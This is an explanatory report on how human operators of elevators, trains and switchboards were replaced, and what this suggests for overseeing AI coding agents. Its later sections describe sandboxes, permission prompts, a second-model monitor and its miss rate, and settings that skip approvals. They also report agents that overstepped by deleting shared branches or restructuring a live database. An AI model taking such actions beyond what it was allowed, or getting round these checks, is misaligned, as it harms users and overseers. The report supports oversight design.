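# What replaced human operators when elevators, trains and switchboards were automated, and what carries over to AI agents

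## What elevator operators, train drivers and switchboard operators did

In the United States in 1920, people worked the controls of nearly every office elevator and metro train, and of most telephone exchanges. Elevator operators moved the car with a rope, a lever or a switch. Motormen drove the trains. Telephone operators, nearly all of them women, connected each call by plugging cords into a switchboard. Machines later took over the controls in all three trades, though at very different speeds.

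Elevator operators, train drivers and switchboard operators worked the controls, but they also checked that it was safe to proceed, noticed trouble, stepped in when something went wrong and answered for the result. In this report, those other duties are called assurance work, and a substitute is any device, rule, inspector, control room or legal duty that took over part of it. The history is newly useful because companies now sell AI agents, which pursue a task through many actions with little human direction, and it is not obvious who does the assurance work for them.

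### The elevator operator

On early elevators, the operator started and stopped the car, chose its direction and controlled how quickly it sped up and slowed down. Three engineers at the elevator manufacturer Otis described these tasks in a 1925 patent application, which the architectural historian Lee Gray quotes in Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*. The operator also chose which calls to answer. Gray explains in Elevator World's *1950s Innovations in Elevator Cab Design* that if the car filled up on the way down, the operator could ignore the remaining calls and go straight to the main floor.

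The Massachusetts Board of Elevator Regulations' *524 CMR 9.00* officially lists the assurance work of elevator operators. It contains 23 instructions that operators of non-automatic elevators, whom the state still licenses, must learn. Fewer than half concern how to move the car. Operators must close and lock the shaft doors before starting, and bring the car level with the landing before opening them. They must keep the load within the car's rated capacity, and if they judge the load too great, they must neither ride nor let anyone else ride. Nobody may get on or off a moving car, or "scuffle or fool" in it. If the car stops suddenly, operators must shut off the power, call the person in charge, keep calm and tell the passengers that they are safer inside than climbing out. They must report defects promptly without attempting repairs, and report all accidents, including those that cause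 only minor injuries.

One instruction was that operators must not depend, in ordinary running, on the automatic switches that stopped a car at the top and bottom of the shaft. The switches were a backup in case the operator failed.

The job also made an identifiable person responsible for the elevator. In Massachusetts, an applicant for an operator's licence must be at least 18 and pass a practical examination, particularly on safeguarding passengers, and the state can suspend the licence of anyone incompetent or untrustworthy. *Section 27-1005* of the New York City Administrative Code puts each power-driven passenger elevator in the charge of a "designated competent operator", but exempts automatic ones.

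Operators also did work that the rules left out. The Massachusetts instructions do not mention illness, but Hall, an operator interviewed in the Los Angeles Times feature *When You Need a Lift*, had caught a fainting pregnant woman, cushioned a heart patient's fall and calmed a crowd in a stuck car. Operators in the city also trained for fires, earthquakes and power cuts. Hall's account is a single case and can't show how often such things happened, but it suggests that a list of official duties will be incomplete.

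### The train crew

Train crews shared their work with signals, towers and dispatchers, which makes it harder to say who did what. The Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that advised the U.S. Congress on technology, sorted it into four functions in its 1976 report *Automatic Train Control*:

- Train protection prevents collisions and derailments, and overrides the other functions.
- Train operation moves the train, regulates its speed, stops it at stations and works the doors.
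- Train supervision assigns routes, dispatches trains and compares their progress with the schedule.
- Communication carries the information that the other three need, including calls for help.

A driver's control tasks fall under train operation. Most of the assurance work falls under train protection, which the agency divided into detecting trains, keeping them apart, preventing conflicting moves at junctions, enforcing speed limits, and watching both the track ahead and conditions on board. The electrical circuits that detect a train work because its wheels and axles connect the two rails. They don't detect a person lying on the track, and for a long time the only way to detect one was for the driver to see them.

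According to the Office of Technology Assessment, block signals covered only about a tenth of the track on Chicago's elevated railway in 1947. Over most of the system, the motorman kept his distance from the train in front by watching for it and following rules. Crews then ranged from two to seven people, but by the mid-1970s most trains had just a motorman and a conductor. The motorman controlled all movement and responded to anything that strayed onto the line. The conductor rode at least a car's length behind him, opened and closed the doors, made announcements and, at some stations, collected fares.

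Boston's trains had one guard for every pair of cars, even though one person could by then operate every door on the train. The agency could not establish why. The guards were reputedly there to help evacuate passengers, but the practice may have been left over from older door equipment. By 1976 the rule was part of a union contract.

Crews did not always do this work well. Between 1964 and 1974 Chicago had 35 train collisions that caused injuries, and human error contributed to every one. Typically the motorman failed to see the train ahead, followed too closely or misjudged his stopping distance. Human error or improper operation also caused about half of the 48 derailments. These figures leave out the collisions that motormen avoided, which nobody counts. Still, they are a reason not to treat the human operator as the standard that every substitute has to match.

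Two terms recur in the history of train automation. Automatic train protection is the equipment that keeps trains apart and within speed limits. Automatic train operation accelerates, brakes and stops them at stations. An international scale now grades railways by how much they leave to people on board:

- Grade 0: the driver runs on sight, without automatic protection.
- Grade 1: the driver controls the train, and automatic protection enforces limits.
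- Grade 2: the train runs and stops itself, while a driver in the cab watches the track and can take over.
- Grade 3: no driver sits in the cab, but an attendant rides on board.
- Grade 4: the train needs no staff on board.

In 1976 no metro had reached the top of that scale. According to *Automatic Train Control*, machines handled normal running in all the metro control systems then in use or under development, and people took over for breakdowns and emergencies. This reversed the Massachusetts instruction about terminal stops, because the person was now there in case the device failed.

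### The telephone operator

The control task at a switchboard was simple. When a lamp lit, the operator plugged in, asked for a number, connected the two lines, and pulled the cords when the call ended. Price (2019), in *Goodbye, Operator*, quotes the historian Kenneth Lipartito on the pace in big cities, where an operator completed several hundred calls an hour at peak times and needed months of practice to reach that speed.

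In the industry's early decades, a switchboard operator also knew her 50 to 100 assigned customers by name, tried to track down people who did not answer, took messages and made wake-up calls. In a crime or medical emergency, a subscriber only had to pick up the handset and she would summon the police or a doctor. The lamp showed her which line was calling, so a frightened caller did not have to explain much. On long-distance boards, operators also timed calls and wrote the tickets the company used for billing. Operators were often the first to learn that a line was dead or noisy, and they reported the fault to the repair staff.

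The switchboard operator's position also gave her the power to do harm. According to what Price calls industry lore, Almon Strowger, a Kansas City undertaker, invented his automatic switch after discovering that the local operator was steering his customers to a rival undertaker, her husband. Whether or not the story is true, the small companies that bought automatic switches advertised them as confidential and free of operators' mistakes. Callers already blamed operators for wrong numbers and missed calls, but once they dialed for themselves, these problems were mostly their own fault.

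### When the operators left

Push-button elevators were first used in homes. John Clark, a Boston engineer, applied for a patent in 1886 on an elevator with two buttons. The rider had to hold one down for the whole trip. Andrew Coyle's 1891 design had a button for every floor and needed only a single press. By 1895 Cyprien Mailloux was designing elevators for private residences and "unskilled persons", as Gray reports in the push-button instalment of Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*. Small apartment buildings came next. Otis applied for a patent on a fully operatorless system for banks of elevators in May 1925, but large office buildings kept their operators for another quarter of a century.

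A strike in 1945 showed how much Manhattan relied on them. On 24 September, 11,000 elevator operators and other maintenance workers walked out of 975 office buildings at the morning rush hour, according to the Timaru Herald's *Liftmen Strike* (1945), and office workers climbed the stairs of the 102-storey Empire State Building. The Timaru Herald's *Commercial Life Paralysed* (1945) reported that 250,000 clothing workers were idle by the second day. Both sides accepted arbitration on the fifth day, according to the Timaru Herald's *Lift Workers’ Strike* (1945), and the strike ended after six days. The union's own account, 32BJ SEIU's *Our History*, says about 1.5 million New Yorkers refused to cross the picket lines.

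Many people stayed out because they could not face the stairs, but many others stayed out in sympathy, which makes that last number an imprecise measure of how much the city depended on its elevator operators. Parziale's (2021) thesis on the strike makes that solidarity the main story.

Operatorless elevators reached offices about five years later. The Southeastern Architectural Archive (2011) identifies the first building to have them as the Atlantic Refining Company's in Dallas, which opened a few months before the California Company Building in New Orleans. The savings on wages were reason enough for owners to switch. The strike may also have contributed, since the timing fits and it had shown owners what a walkout could do, but it had ended in a ten-year peace agreement. According to Realtime1960s' *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction* (1963), which retells a news story from that November,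 the Empire State Building's managers planned to spend $2 million on 58 automatic elevators and recover it within five years by dismissing 65 operators. The union's president counted 10,000 elevator operators in New York then, down from 35,000 in 1950.

Operators had also made some passengers feel safe, though no list of their duties included this. The same story reports that some young women would not board an empty automatic car and waited until half a dozen people were inside. No police figures showed that crime had risen, but some newer buildings put television cameras in their elevators, and a doorman watched the screens in the lobby.

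The telephone companies took longer. The first automatic exchange opened in La Porte, Indiana, in 1892, but the Bell System, the AT&T group that dominated American telephony, did not open a fully automatic exchange until December 1921. Feigenbaum and Gross (2020), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, found that AT&T mechanised over half of the national network between 1920 and 1940, one city at a time, and that the number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent once a city switched to dial. Some manual exchanges stayed in use into the 1970s, and a few for longer.

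Driverless metros are the most recent of the three. Small unmanned vehicles ran at Dallas-Fort Worth Airport in the mid-1970s. City lines followed in the 1980s, including Kobe's in 1981 and Lille's in 1983.

The size of each workforce only loosely follows these dates. The figures below, in thousands, come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Major Occupation Group of the Experienced Civilian Labor Force, by Sex* and the detailed occupation tables printed with it.

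| Year | Elevator operators | Telephone operators | Streetcar, subway and elevated-railway motormen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 13 | 19 | 37 |
| 1910 | 25 | 98 | 56 |
| 1920 | 41 | 190 | 63 |
| 1930 | 68 | 249 | 58 |
| 1940 | 87 | 214 | 39 |
| 1950 | 97 | 375 | 27 |
| 1960 | 77 | 372 | 8 |
| 1970 | 37 | 420 | no separate figure |

The number of motormen fell because cities were closing their streetcar lines. Automation cannot explain the fall, which was nearly complete before any driverless metro opened. The number of telephone operators in the table kept growing long after the dial arrived. Price's figures differ from the census, with a peak of about 342,000 at mid-century, under 250,000 in 1960 and 40,000 in 1984. The census probably included people who ran switchboards for hotels and offices. Operators went on handling the calls that a dial could not, such as directory enquiries and conference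 calls.

Only elevator operator disappeared as an occupation. The economist James Bessen examined the 270 detailed occupations in the 1950 census and found that automation had eliminated only that one, according to the World Economic Forum's *One. That's how many careers automation has eliminated in the last 60*, which summarises his working paper. A few operators still remain. Elevator World's *The Same as It Was* describes protests over a plan to reassign two dozen of them from New York's deepest subway stations, and attendants at the Churchill Downs racecourse who give directions while discreetly checking wristbands.

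### AI agents and the people who check them

An AI agent is a program built around an AI model that works towards a goal by taking actions, such as running commands on a computer, editing files or filling in forms on websites, and using the result of each action to choose the next. The developer is the company that builds the model, and the deployer is the person or organisation that puts it to use.

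Several parties currently share the checking. Developers test models before release and monitor some of their use, partly with other AI models. Deployers decide which files, accounts and websites an agent can reach. Users may get permission prompts to approve actions before the agent takes them, or may only read the finished work. They can often turn the prompts off for whole classes of action. Nobody examines or licenses users for this role the way Massachusetts does with elevator operators.

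The comparison between AI agents and the older machines is loose in one respect. An official could write down an elevator operator's duties before anyone removed the operator. An agent often takes over from a programmer or clerk who checked the work while doing it, so there may be no list of duties to start from except the one the older jobs supply.

| Assurance work | Elevator operator | Train driver and crew | Telephone operator |
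|---|---|---|---|
| Checking that it is safe to proceed | Doors shut and locked; load within capacity; car level with the landing | Track clear; distance from the train ahead; speed within limits; doors shut | Line free; right party connected |
| Noticing trouble | Defects; sudden stops; reckless or ill passengers | People or objects on the track; faults on board | Dead or noisy lines; callers in distress |
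| Stepping in | Stop the car; cut the power; keep passengers calm and inside; call for help | Brake; drive by hand when automatic equipment fails; help evacuate passengers | Summon police or doctors; search for a person who does not answer |
| Answering for the result | Licence open to suspension; duty to report accidents | Blame for operating errors after a collision or derailment | Blame for wrong numbers and missed calls; written record of long-distance calls |

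## What design documents and company archives show about who took over the work

Engineers had to work out what elevator operators did before they could build elevators that ran without them. Their patents record what they found, because an inventor has to explain what a device does and what was wrong with earlier ones.

In 1902 the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society that promoted engineering, sent a committee to examine Otis's push-button elevator for private houses. The committee wrote that a designer could leave a great deal to an attendant's discretion, but that an elevator run by unskilled riders, with nobody nearby to correct their mistakes, needed a response to every combination of events. According to Elevator World, the members tried all the combinations they could think of on a working elevator in Philadelphia, then recommended the inventors for a medal.

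One of those inventors, John Ihlder, had designed a safeguard for the doors in 1897. Opening the car door or any door to the shaft broke the electrical circuit, and the car could not move again until someone shut the door. Engineers use the term "interlock" for a device that makes an unsafe action impossible. Otis advertised the elevator with a drawing of a small girl on tiptoe, pressing the button.

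### One ride in a ten-storey building

A house elevator answered one call at a time, which made it impractical in a busy building. In 1925, the year they listed the operator's tasks, the Otis engineers David Lindquist, Edward Dunn and David Larson applied for patents on three systems that could carry many passengers on one trip. Two kept an operator. The third was fully automatic and became known as collective control, because the car collected everyone travelling in the same direction.

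Gray, in Elevator World, takes the case of a ten-storey building where passengers board at the first floor for the second, fourth and fifth. Suppose that people on the third and eighth floors have also pressed their buttons to go down. The ride then goes like this:

1. The passengers open the doors by hand and step in. A switch under the car floor registers their weight, and once they have closed the car door, the shaft door closes by itself. An operator would have judged when everyone was safely aboard.
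2. They press the buttons for their floors. Two steel tapes, one fixed to the top of the car and one to the bottom, wind and unwind as it moves, and turn a floor selector beside the motor. The selector carries a contact past a row of switches, one for each floor, and the car stops wherever somebody has pressed a button. An operator would have watched for the floor and judged how far short of it to start slowing down.
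3. The car passes the third floor on the way up, because the person waiting there wants to go down. It would have stopped for anyone going up. An operator would have decided whom to collect and in what order.
4. After the fifth floor the car is empty and the highest call is from the eighth, but it goes on to the tenth, where metal cams in the shaft trip a switch that reverses it. An operator would have judged when to turn back.
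5. On the way down the car stops at the eighth floor and the third. If the person who called has wandered off and nobody opens the doors within a few seconds, it leaves. An operator would have looked to see whether anyone was coming.
6. At the first floor the passengers get out, the floor switch registers that their weight has gone, the shaft door closes and the car parks. An operator would have made sure that no door stood open behind them.

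Most of these devices replaced the operator's judgement with a fixed rule, and a sensible operator would sometimes have done better. When traffic was light, for example, the automatic round trip to the tenth floor could be wasted. Otis evidently knew this, because it offered apartment buildings a key switch to turn the round trip off at such times.

The inventors gave passengers fewer emergency controls than they had given operators. In the first of the 1925 systems, the operator had one switch that cut the power and braked the car, and another, behind a glass cover, that let the car run with its doors open in case a fire disabled them. The passengers' panel in the automatic system had only floor buttons, a direction switch and the switch that stopped the car, so riders could not override the door interlock. The devices in the ride described above respond to the car's position, its doors,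 the buttons and the weight on the floor, but none of them detects smoke, illness or a fight.

The elevators that Otis sold were cruder than the patent. According to Elevator World, riders of the passenger-operated version in 1926 and 1927 had to open and close the doors themselves when getting in and out. Otis fitted power doors only to the version with an operator. It never explained why, but Gray suspects that the power doors of the time were not safe enough with nobody watching them. The passenger therefore took over the operator's work at the doors, and the interlock kept the car from moving while a door was open. A rider who forgot to close a door left the car stranded for everyone else.

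In its publicity from those years, Otis promised transport that was "safer and surer than human hands and heads". An Otis speaker told building owners in 1927 that operators for two elevators running day and night cost about $4,000 a year. That figure is easy to check, since the speaker assumed four operators at about $1,000 each, but checking the safety claim would require accident records.

Westinghouse, another manufacturer, had a more ambitious design. In *Elevator control system*, a patent he applied for in 1929, Lewis (1934) proposed to automate everything that elevators with attendants had done. But his requirements for modern service all concerned traffic. Cars should spread out through the building, stop only for people going their way, and drop out of service when few people were travelling. For safety, the current that started the car had to pass through a switch on every shaft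 door and another on the car gate, so the car could not start if any shaft door or the gate was open.

Lewis also included a load switch. When the load reached a set value, the car ignored further calls from the landings and, if it was waiting at the end of the line for its departure time, left at once. This was almost the opposite of the Massachusetts rule against moving an overloaded car. The switch replaced the operator's judgement that there was no room for anyone else, but it did not stop a car that was too heavy to move safely.

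### What manufacturers added in the 1950s

In 1953, Charles Lerch, who had left Otis to start his own company in Chicago, returned to the problem of full cars. He wrote in a patent application that load switches had not been very satisfactory, because passengers' weights vary so much and the mechanisms were hard to keep accurate. According to Elevator World, Lerch instead used a floor of square panels on springs, each with a small switch beneath it. The car skipped calls when people were standing on most of the panels.

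Lerch was promoting a rival device, so his complaint should be discounted somewhat. But it is a rare report of how a type of patented device had worked in buildings, and it came 24 years after Lewis's application. An inventor applying for a patent has to explain how a device would work, but doesn't have to show that it kept working. Later evidence of how devices performed is often missing too. In 1954 an office building in San Antonio installed another of Lerch's inventions, a sign that flashed "OUT" to warn people on the landing that passengers were about to leave the car. The owner's president promised to observe the results closely, but Gray could find nothing more about the results.

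Doors were a more serious problem, because a door that closes under power can hit someone. Two Otis engineers, William Bruns and Samuel Davis, wrote in a 1952 patent that an attendant who starts the car also "acts as a guard" against this, and that automatic cars had no such guard. Elevator World's *Door Reversal Devices* traces the substitutes:

- Westinghouse applied for a patent in 1929 on light beams across the doorway, which stopped and reopened the door when someone broke them.
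- A 1937 design put a flexible rubber strip on the door's edge, but the door had to touch a passenger before it reversed.
- Otis's 1952 system created an electrical field along the edge and reversed the door when a body came within four inches.
- In 1956 a construction supervisor in Mobile, Alabama, argued that even these doors frightened people who were not used to elevators. His company laid rubber mats on the landings, and the doors stayed open while anyone stood on one.

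People still handled unusual cases. If someone held a door for a long time, the light-beam and electrical-field systems lit a lamp on the panel of a dispatcher, who supervised all the building's cars.

Manufacturers also tried to replace the operator's voice. Westinghouse installed a "Phantom Voice" in one of the ten elevators at New York's National Distillers Building in 1954, and Otis introduced its "Elevoice" a year later. Most of the recorded messages collected in Elevator World's *Talking Elevators* were routine, such as requests to press a floor button or let go of the door. If a fault stopped the car, a recording, which in one version began "Be calm", told passengers that a protective device had stopped it and told them to press the alarm bell to notify the engineer.

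An operator would have offered the same reassurance and also called for help, but in the talking elevator the passengers had to raise the alarm. The New Yorker reported in 1954 that owners would keep operators in their new automatic cars until tenants were brave enough to press the buttons, and would then dismiss the operators and turn off the recorded voice.

Joshua Shirley, a construction supervisor at Otis, did not believe that elevators without operators could cope with heavy office traffic. His "Telestarter", which he patented in 1952, moved the operator from the car to a console, preferably on the first floor. Each car had a two-way speaker and a television camera pointed at its entrance. The operator watched people get in, asked where they were going, pressed the button for them and sent the car off.

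Shirley's main aim was to free the floor space an operator took up. His design also kept more of the assurance work than any of the automatic systems did, since someone outside the car could still see who had boarded and talk to a frightened passenger. That person could no longer hold a door or catch someone who fainted, and might have had several cars to watch. The doormen who watched elevator cameras in some New York lobbies in 1963 did part of the same job, though their elevators were automatic.

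### Why AT&T took most of a century

Unlike patents, which describe one device at a time, company archives can also show how the rest of a business had to change around a device. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, asked why AT&T did not replace its last local switchboard until 1978, although Strowger had invented an automatic switch in 1889.

The economists Feigenbaum and Gross studied the company's reasons through its archives, including a 1937 internal history of automatic switching. To measure the effects, they needed to know when each city changed over, but AT&T had kept no complete list. Local newspapers had announced the dates because people had to know when to start dialing. The economists reviewed more than 26,000 newspaper pages, added AT&T's own list of large cities, and identified 688 cities that had changed over by April 1940.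 They then used census records from 1910 to 1940 to compare each city's telephone workforce before and after the change, using cities that had not yet changed as the control group. This part of the study covered cities of up to 100,000 people, where the change usually happened all at once.

They say the delay occurred because almost everything else in the business depended on operators. AT&T had designed its telephones, numbers and directories for callers who spoke to a person. It billed customers using tickets that operators wrote. Operators' wages made up most of the costs that rose with the number of calls, and regulators approved prices that reflected those costs.

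In a small model of the argument, each activity in the firm, such as billing, needs both its own task and switching. Automating either one cuts the activity's cost by α/2. If both are manual or both are automatic, they fit together, which saves a further β. The activity costs 1 − β with everything manual and 1 − α/2 with only the switching automated. Automating the switching alone therefore raises the cost whenever β is larger than α/2, even though the automation itself saves α/2. Automating everything lowers the cost to 1 − α − β, but the firm then has to pay to convert every task. The model doesn't measure how large β was at AT&T, so the argument relies on the archives for that.

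The need to change everything together explains the first 30 years of delay better than the next 60. The economists point to town size to explain the later delay. A network of 45,000 subscribers has about a billion possible connections, so manual switching became unwieldy in big cities first, while a machine saved little in a small town. By 1940, 98 percent of the 50 largest cities in their sample had at least partly automated, compared with 7 percent of those outside the largest 500.

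AT&T's regulated monopoly does not easily explain its slow automation, because regulators let it earn a return on the capital it invested, which gave it a reason to buy machines. The change from the first automatic exchange to the last manual one lasted from 1912 to 1976 in Britain and from 1912 to 1991 in Australia. Those cases count against a purely American cause, but they are weaker evidence about competition because a state-owned postal organisation ran the telephones in both countries.

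When a city changed over to automatic switching, older operators were more likely to stay than young ones, perhaps because the calls that still needed an operator were harder. The number of clerks and mechanics grew, and they seem to have taken over some of the operators' remaining tasks as well as new work on the machines. The small number of managers and quality inspectors also grew slightly, although the workforce as a whole shrank by about 30 percent.

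Callers took over the rest of the operators' work, without pay. They looked up the number, dialed it, and checked whether they had reached the right person. AT&T had to change its numbers to make this possible. Callers were used to asking for an exchange by name, so the company printed letters on the dial to let them dial the start of the name. It used newspapers, radio, cinema previews and demonstrations to teach people to dial. Some callers resented the work, and some may have hired secretaries to do it.

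The study counts jobs, so it doesn't measure how well the new system worked for callers in trouble, who had to dial to reach an operator instead of just lifting the handset.

### Sandboxes, credentials and permission settings

The makers of AI coding agents, which write and run software, have published design documents. Like Otis's patents, these documents describe what the machine cannot do, what it may do freely and when a person has to decide.

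The closest counterpart to a door interlock is a sandbox, a set of limits that the computer's operating system enforces on the agent. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes one for the company's coding agent, Claude Code. The agent and any program it starts can change files only in the folder where the agent is working, and can reach the internet only through a proxy, a program that controls their connections. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a similar sandbox for its agent, Codex, with network access turned off by default.

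Designers can also limit an agent's credentials, the passwords and keys that open accounts. On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's reasoning that if a credential never enters the sandbox, nobody can steal it from there. This holds whether the threat is a careless user, an attacker or an unexpected move by the model. The approach shares the main advantage of an interlock, which is that nobody has to recognise the danger when it arises.

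Permission prompts are closer to an elevator that requires passengers to confirm that the doors are shut. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users approve 93 percent of prompts, and over time many stop paying close attention. The company therefore built an alternative that sorts actions into three tiers. The agent may always read and search files. It may also edit files inside the project, because the user can review those changes through version control, which records each version of the code. A second AI model checks everything else, such as commands and web requests, and blocks whatever looks dangerous or goes beyond what the user asked for.

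That second model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. It replaces the operator's judgement, and it sometimes misjudges. In Anthropic's own test on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, it missed 17 percent. In most of the misses the company examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent.

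Coding agents also have a counterpart to the emergency switch behind glass. Claude Code has a setting that skips all permission prompts, and OpenAI lets Codex users combine "danger-full-access" with an instruction never to ask for approval. Otis gave its override to operators and left it off the passengers' panel, but the makers of coding agents offer theirs to ordinary users, who may turn it on because the prompts are tiresome. OpenAI is stricter with its own staff. The settings in its *Running Codex safely* allow only the two more limited sandbox modes and require approval before an agent contacts an unfamiliar website.

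### When an agent's task has a short list of states and a safe stop

Interlocks suit elevators even though an elevator can be in hundreds of millions of states. The ten-storey building has 18 call buttons on its landings and ten in the car, and each is either pressed or not, which makes about 268 million combinations before counting the car's position. The Franklin Institute's committee could not have tried them all.

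The elevator is manageable because its door circuit works independently of the buttons. An open door cuts the current whatever passengers have pressed, so an inspector can check the doors without considering every possible call. Only a few states matter for the danger of moving with a door open, and a simple switch can detect each one.

Some dangers from an AI agent have the same form. Without knowing the task, a computer can check whether a file lies outside the project folder, whether a website is on the approved list and whether a password is present. A sandbox can therefore prevent whole classes of harm, however strangely the agent behaves.

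Other dangers depend on what the user meant. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (lines of work on the code). The agent prepared to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The same command could be right in another conversation, and no switch can detect the difference. Anthropic's checker starts with more than twenty rules about what to block. The company also removes permissions that would let an agent run almost any program unchecked, and admits that any list of them will "inevitably be incomplete".

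The elevator's other advantage is that stopping is nearly always safe. Passengers are stuck and perhaps frightened, but the car stays where it is. Otis provided for one exception, fire. Similarly, if an agent editing code under version control stops halfway, the user has some unfinished work but can go back to the earlier version. In auto mode, Claude Code stops and asks the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, and shuts down if there is no user to ask.

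Stopping an agent protects much less once it has acted on something outside the project. Anthropic's internal log of incidents includes an agent that tried to restructure a live company database. Halting such a job partway could leave the data worse off than finishing it or never starting. Stopping an agent also doesn't undo the messages it has already sent. For these tasks, the useful time to stop is before the first irreversible step, which somebody has to identify in advance.

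An agent's task is most like an elevator ride when the agent works on a copy, with test data and no live credentials, and a person or a separate test decides later whether to use the result. Many tasks could be set up this way, but Anthropic notes that a sandbox needs new settings for each new ability, and that work requiring the network or the wider computer breaks the isolation. People often want an agent because it can send the message or update the database.

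That pressure to open the sandbox has little parallel in elevators, where hardly anyone needs the car to move with its doors open. It also makes a design document a poor guide to how well a sandbox contains an agent in practice. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026), Anthropic prefers fixed limits to relying on prompts or the model's good behaviour alone, but has had to redesign some of those limits after failures, some of them along network routes it had deliberately left open.

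## Safety codes written for machines without operators

A safety code is a set of written technical rules for designing, testing and maintaining a kind of machine. Once a government adopts it, manufacturers and owners have to comply. The people who wrote codes for elevators and trains had to turn an operator's good habits, such as never starting with a door open, into requirements that someone else could check.

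### New York's speed limit

Between 1911 and 1914 San Francisco, Boston and New York began to regulate the fast elevators that tall buildings needed. *Safety Standards Enable Elevators to Reach New Heights*, published by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) and written by two veterans of its elevator committee, describes these early rules, which the cities based mostly on field experience, anecdotes and accident reports. New York's building code of 1911 limited elevators to 700 feet a minute, which reflected what a human operator could handle. At that speed a car travelled almost 12 feet, about one storey, every second, and the operator had to judge when to start slowing down.

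In the late 1920s the city's limit on elevator speed conflicted with plans for the Empire State Building, whose architects wanted cars that ran at up to 1,200 feet a minute. Such elevators already existed, and automatic controls stopped them at each floor without relying on the operator's reflexes. ASME's committee and the city's officials, several of whom belonged to both groups, campaigned successfully for a higher limit. But the city could not finish revising its code before late 1931, and the building was due to open on 1 May that year. Otis therefore installed elevators capable of the higher speed and set them to run at 700 feet a minute. After the revision it could readjust 54 of them and have the city inspect them again.

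The limit on the machine was based on operators' ability to stop it, so it became outdated once a device took over the stopping. Operators stayed for three more decades.

### Who sat on the committees

California's rules show how much a committee's membership and the evidence it received could matter. In 1915 the state's Industrial Accident Commission set up elevator committees in San Francisco and Los Angeles. According to Elevator World's *California’s Elevator Safety Orders, 1915-1918*, they included public officials and inspectors as well as members from building owners' associations, the elevator constructors' union, insurance companies, ironworks and Otis. The county coroner was the first chairman of the San Francisco committee, and both chairmen of the Los Angeles committee worked for Otis.

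The committees published 37 draft orders in early 1916, took comments at a hearing in each city and put a revised set into force that October. They then started over and produced a second edition in April 1918, which lasted until 1925.

The first hearings seem to have loosened some orders and tightened others. The draft order on limit switches, which stop a car that runs past the end of its travel, had eight paragraphs, including rules on where owners should keep the key to the pit and what to write on the signs. The adopted order had three paragraphs and kept only the requirements for the stopping devices.

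The commission lengthened its order on ropes after a witness in San Francisco presented evidence that a badly fastened cable had killed someone. Nobody had conclusive data on fastenings, so the commission had an engineering firm pull samples apart, three of each kind where possible. Every method of fastening held if workers did it properly, but no rope reached the strength listed in its maker's catalogue, usually because the fastening had weakened it. The new order required a socket at least four times as long as the rope's diameter, which an inspector could check with a ruler.

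### The door rule

ASME began work on a national elevator code in 1918 with the federal Bureau of Standards. The members argued most about shaft doors, so the bureau sent people to inspect thousands of them in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and New York. *Results of a Survey of Elevator Interlocks* (Oakes and Dickinson, 1921) reports the findings.

Builders were using two kinds of electrical protection. A contact stops the car from moving while a door is open. An interlock also keeps each door locked while the car is elsewhere. The difference mattered because about a third of the accidents were falls down the shaft, and 30 percent of the ordinary door latches in one part of the survey did not work.

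Oakes and Dickinson concluded that missing interlocks accounted for 73.8 percent of the deaths among the public. The figure is less exact than it looks, because it comes from newspaper reports of 407 deaths and newspapers may have favoured certain kinds of accident. But coroners' records show a similar pattern in Manhattan, where 627 of the 721 people killed by elevators between 1907 and 1918 had fallen down the shaft or been crushed at its doors.

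The engineers' proposed rule put numbers and failure conditions in place of an operator's care:

- A door counted as locked within 4 inches of full closure, provided that nobody on the landing could open it further.
- An interlock could not depend on stretched springs or on a single electrical circuit.
- It had to work even if nobody oiled it.
- If a simple contact failed, the failure had to show itself by stopping the car from starting.

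Engineers call a machine "fail-safe" if a fault leads to a known safe state, as the last of these requirements demands.

The survey also showed that people defeated the devices with the emergency release, which let a car run with its doors open. In uptown Manhattan the inspectors checked 504 landings served by 43 elevators. At 148 landings someone had left the release on although nothing was wrong, and at another 131 the equipment had broken down, so more than half the landings had no working protection. Oakes and Dickinson proposed that the release work only while the operator held it. A similar rule for coding agents would turn off the setting that skips permission prompts unless the user kept renewing it.

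Good data could also be a reason not to make a rule. Some interlocks let a door open only when the car was within 3 or 4 inches of the landing, to stop people tripping. But an insurance company's list of tripping accidents from 1919 showed that most happened when the car was already less than 3 inches from the landing, so the engineers saw no need to require the feature.

The first national elevator code, later known as A17, appeared in 1921 with 99 rules. One of them, reprinted in Elevator World's *The American Safety Code for Elevators and Escalators, Part 3*, required a door or gate with an electric contact at every entrance to a passenger car. The rule let "button-control" elevators run with the gate open if nobody was inside, presumably so that a rider who left the gate open could not strand the car.

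Later editions covered other things that operators had done. Operators had turned people away and refused to move overloaded cars. Without them, passengers crowded into automatic cars, so the 1955 edition required passenger elevators to handle 25 percent more than their rated load, according to ASME. A rule for recalling cars during a fire came only in 1973.

ASME, a private society, publishes the A17 elevator code, which becomes law only where a government adopts it. An archived copy of ASME's *Safety Code for Elevators and Escalators* (2004) lists Minnesota, Montana, Michigan, Ohio and Kansas City among the places that required that edition.

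### The "competent operator" clause

New York's law contains both the old and new approaches. The New York City Administrative Code requires the operator of a power-driven elevator to be at least 18, free from serious physical or mental defects, trained as the city's commissioner requires, and chosen for the ability to work carefully. If the commissioner finds an operator incompetent, the owner must stop that person from operating the elevator.

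The operator requirements don't apply to automatic elevators, or to those that move only while the rider holds a button down. The exemption doesn't need to name a substitute for the operator, because technical rules elsewhere cover the doors, the load and the stopping. Those rules have to be far more detailed. A commissioner can decide whether an operator is "careful" by watching them work, but nobody can build a safe door without first deciding how many inches of gap still count as shut.

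The law treats both kinds of elevator alike after an accident. If part of the machinery fails or breaks, the owner may not run the elevator until someone has made it safe and the commissioner has inspected it again.

### Who is responsible for what on a train

The division of work between people and equipment is scattered over many rules for elevators, but railways have it in one table from IEC 62267, the International Electrotechnical Commission's safety standard for automated urban railways. *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024), published by Britain's rail safety regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, reproduces the table. Below, "staff" means operating staff are responsible for a function, and "system" means technical equipment performs it.

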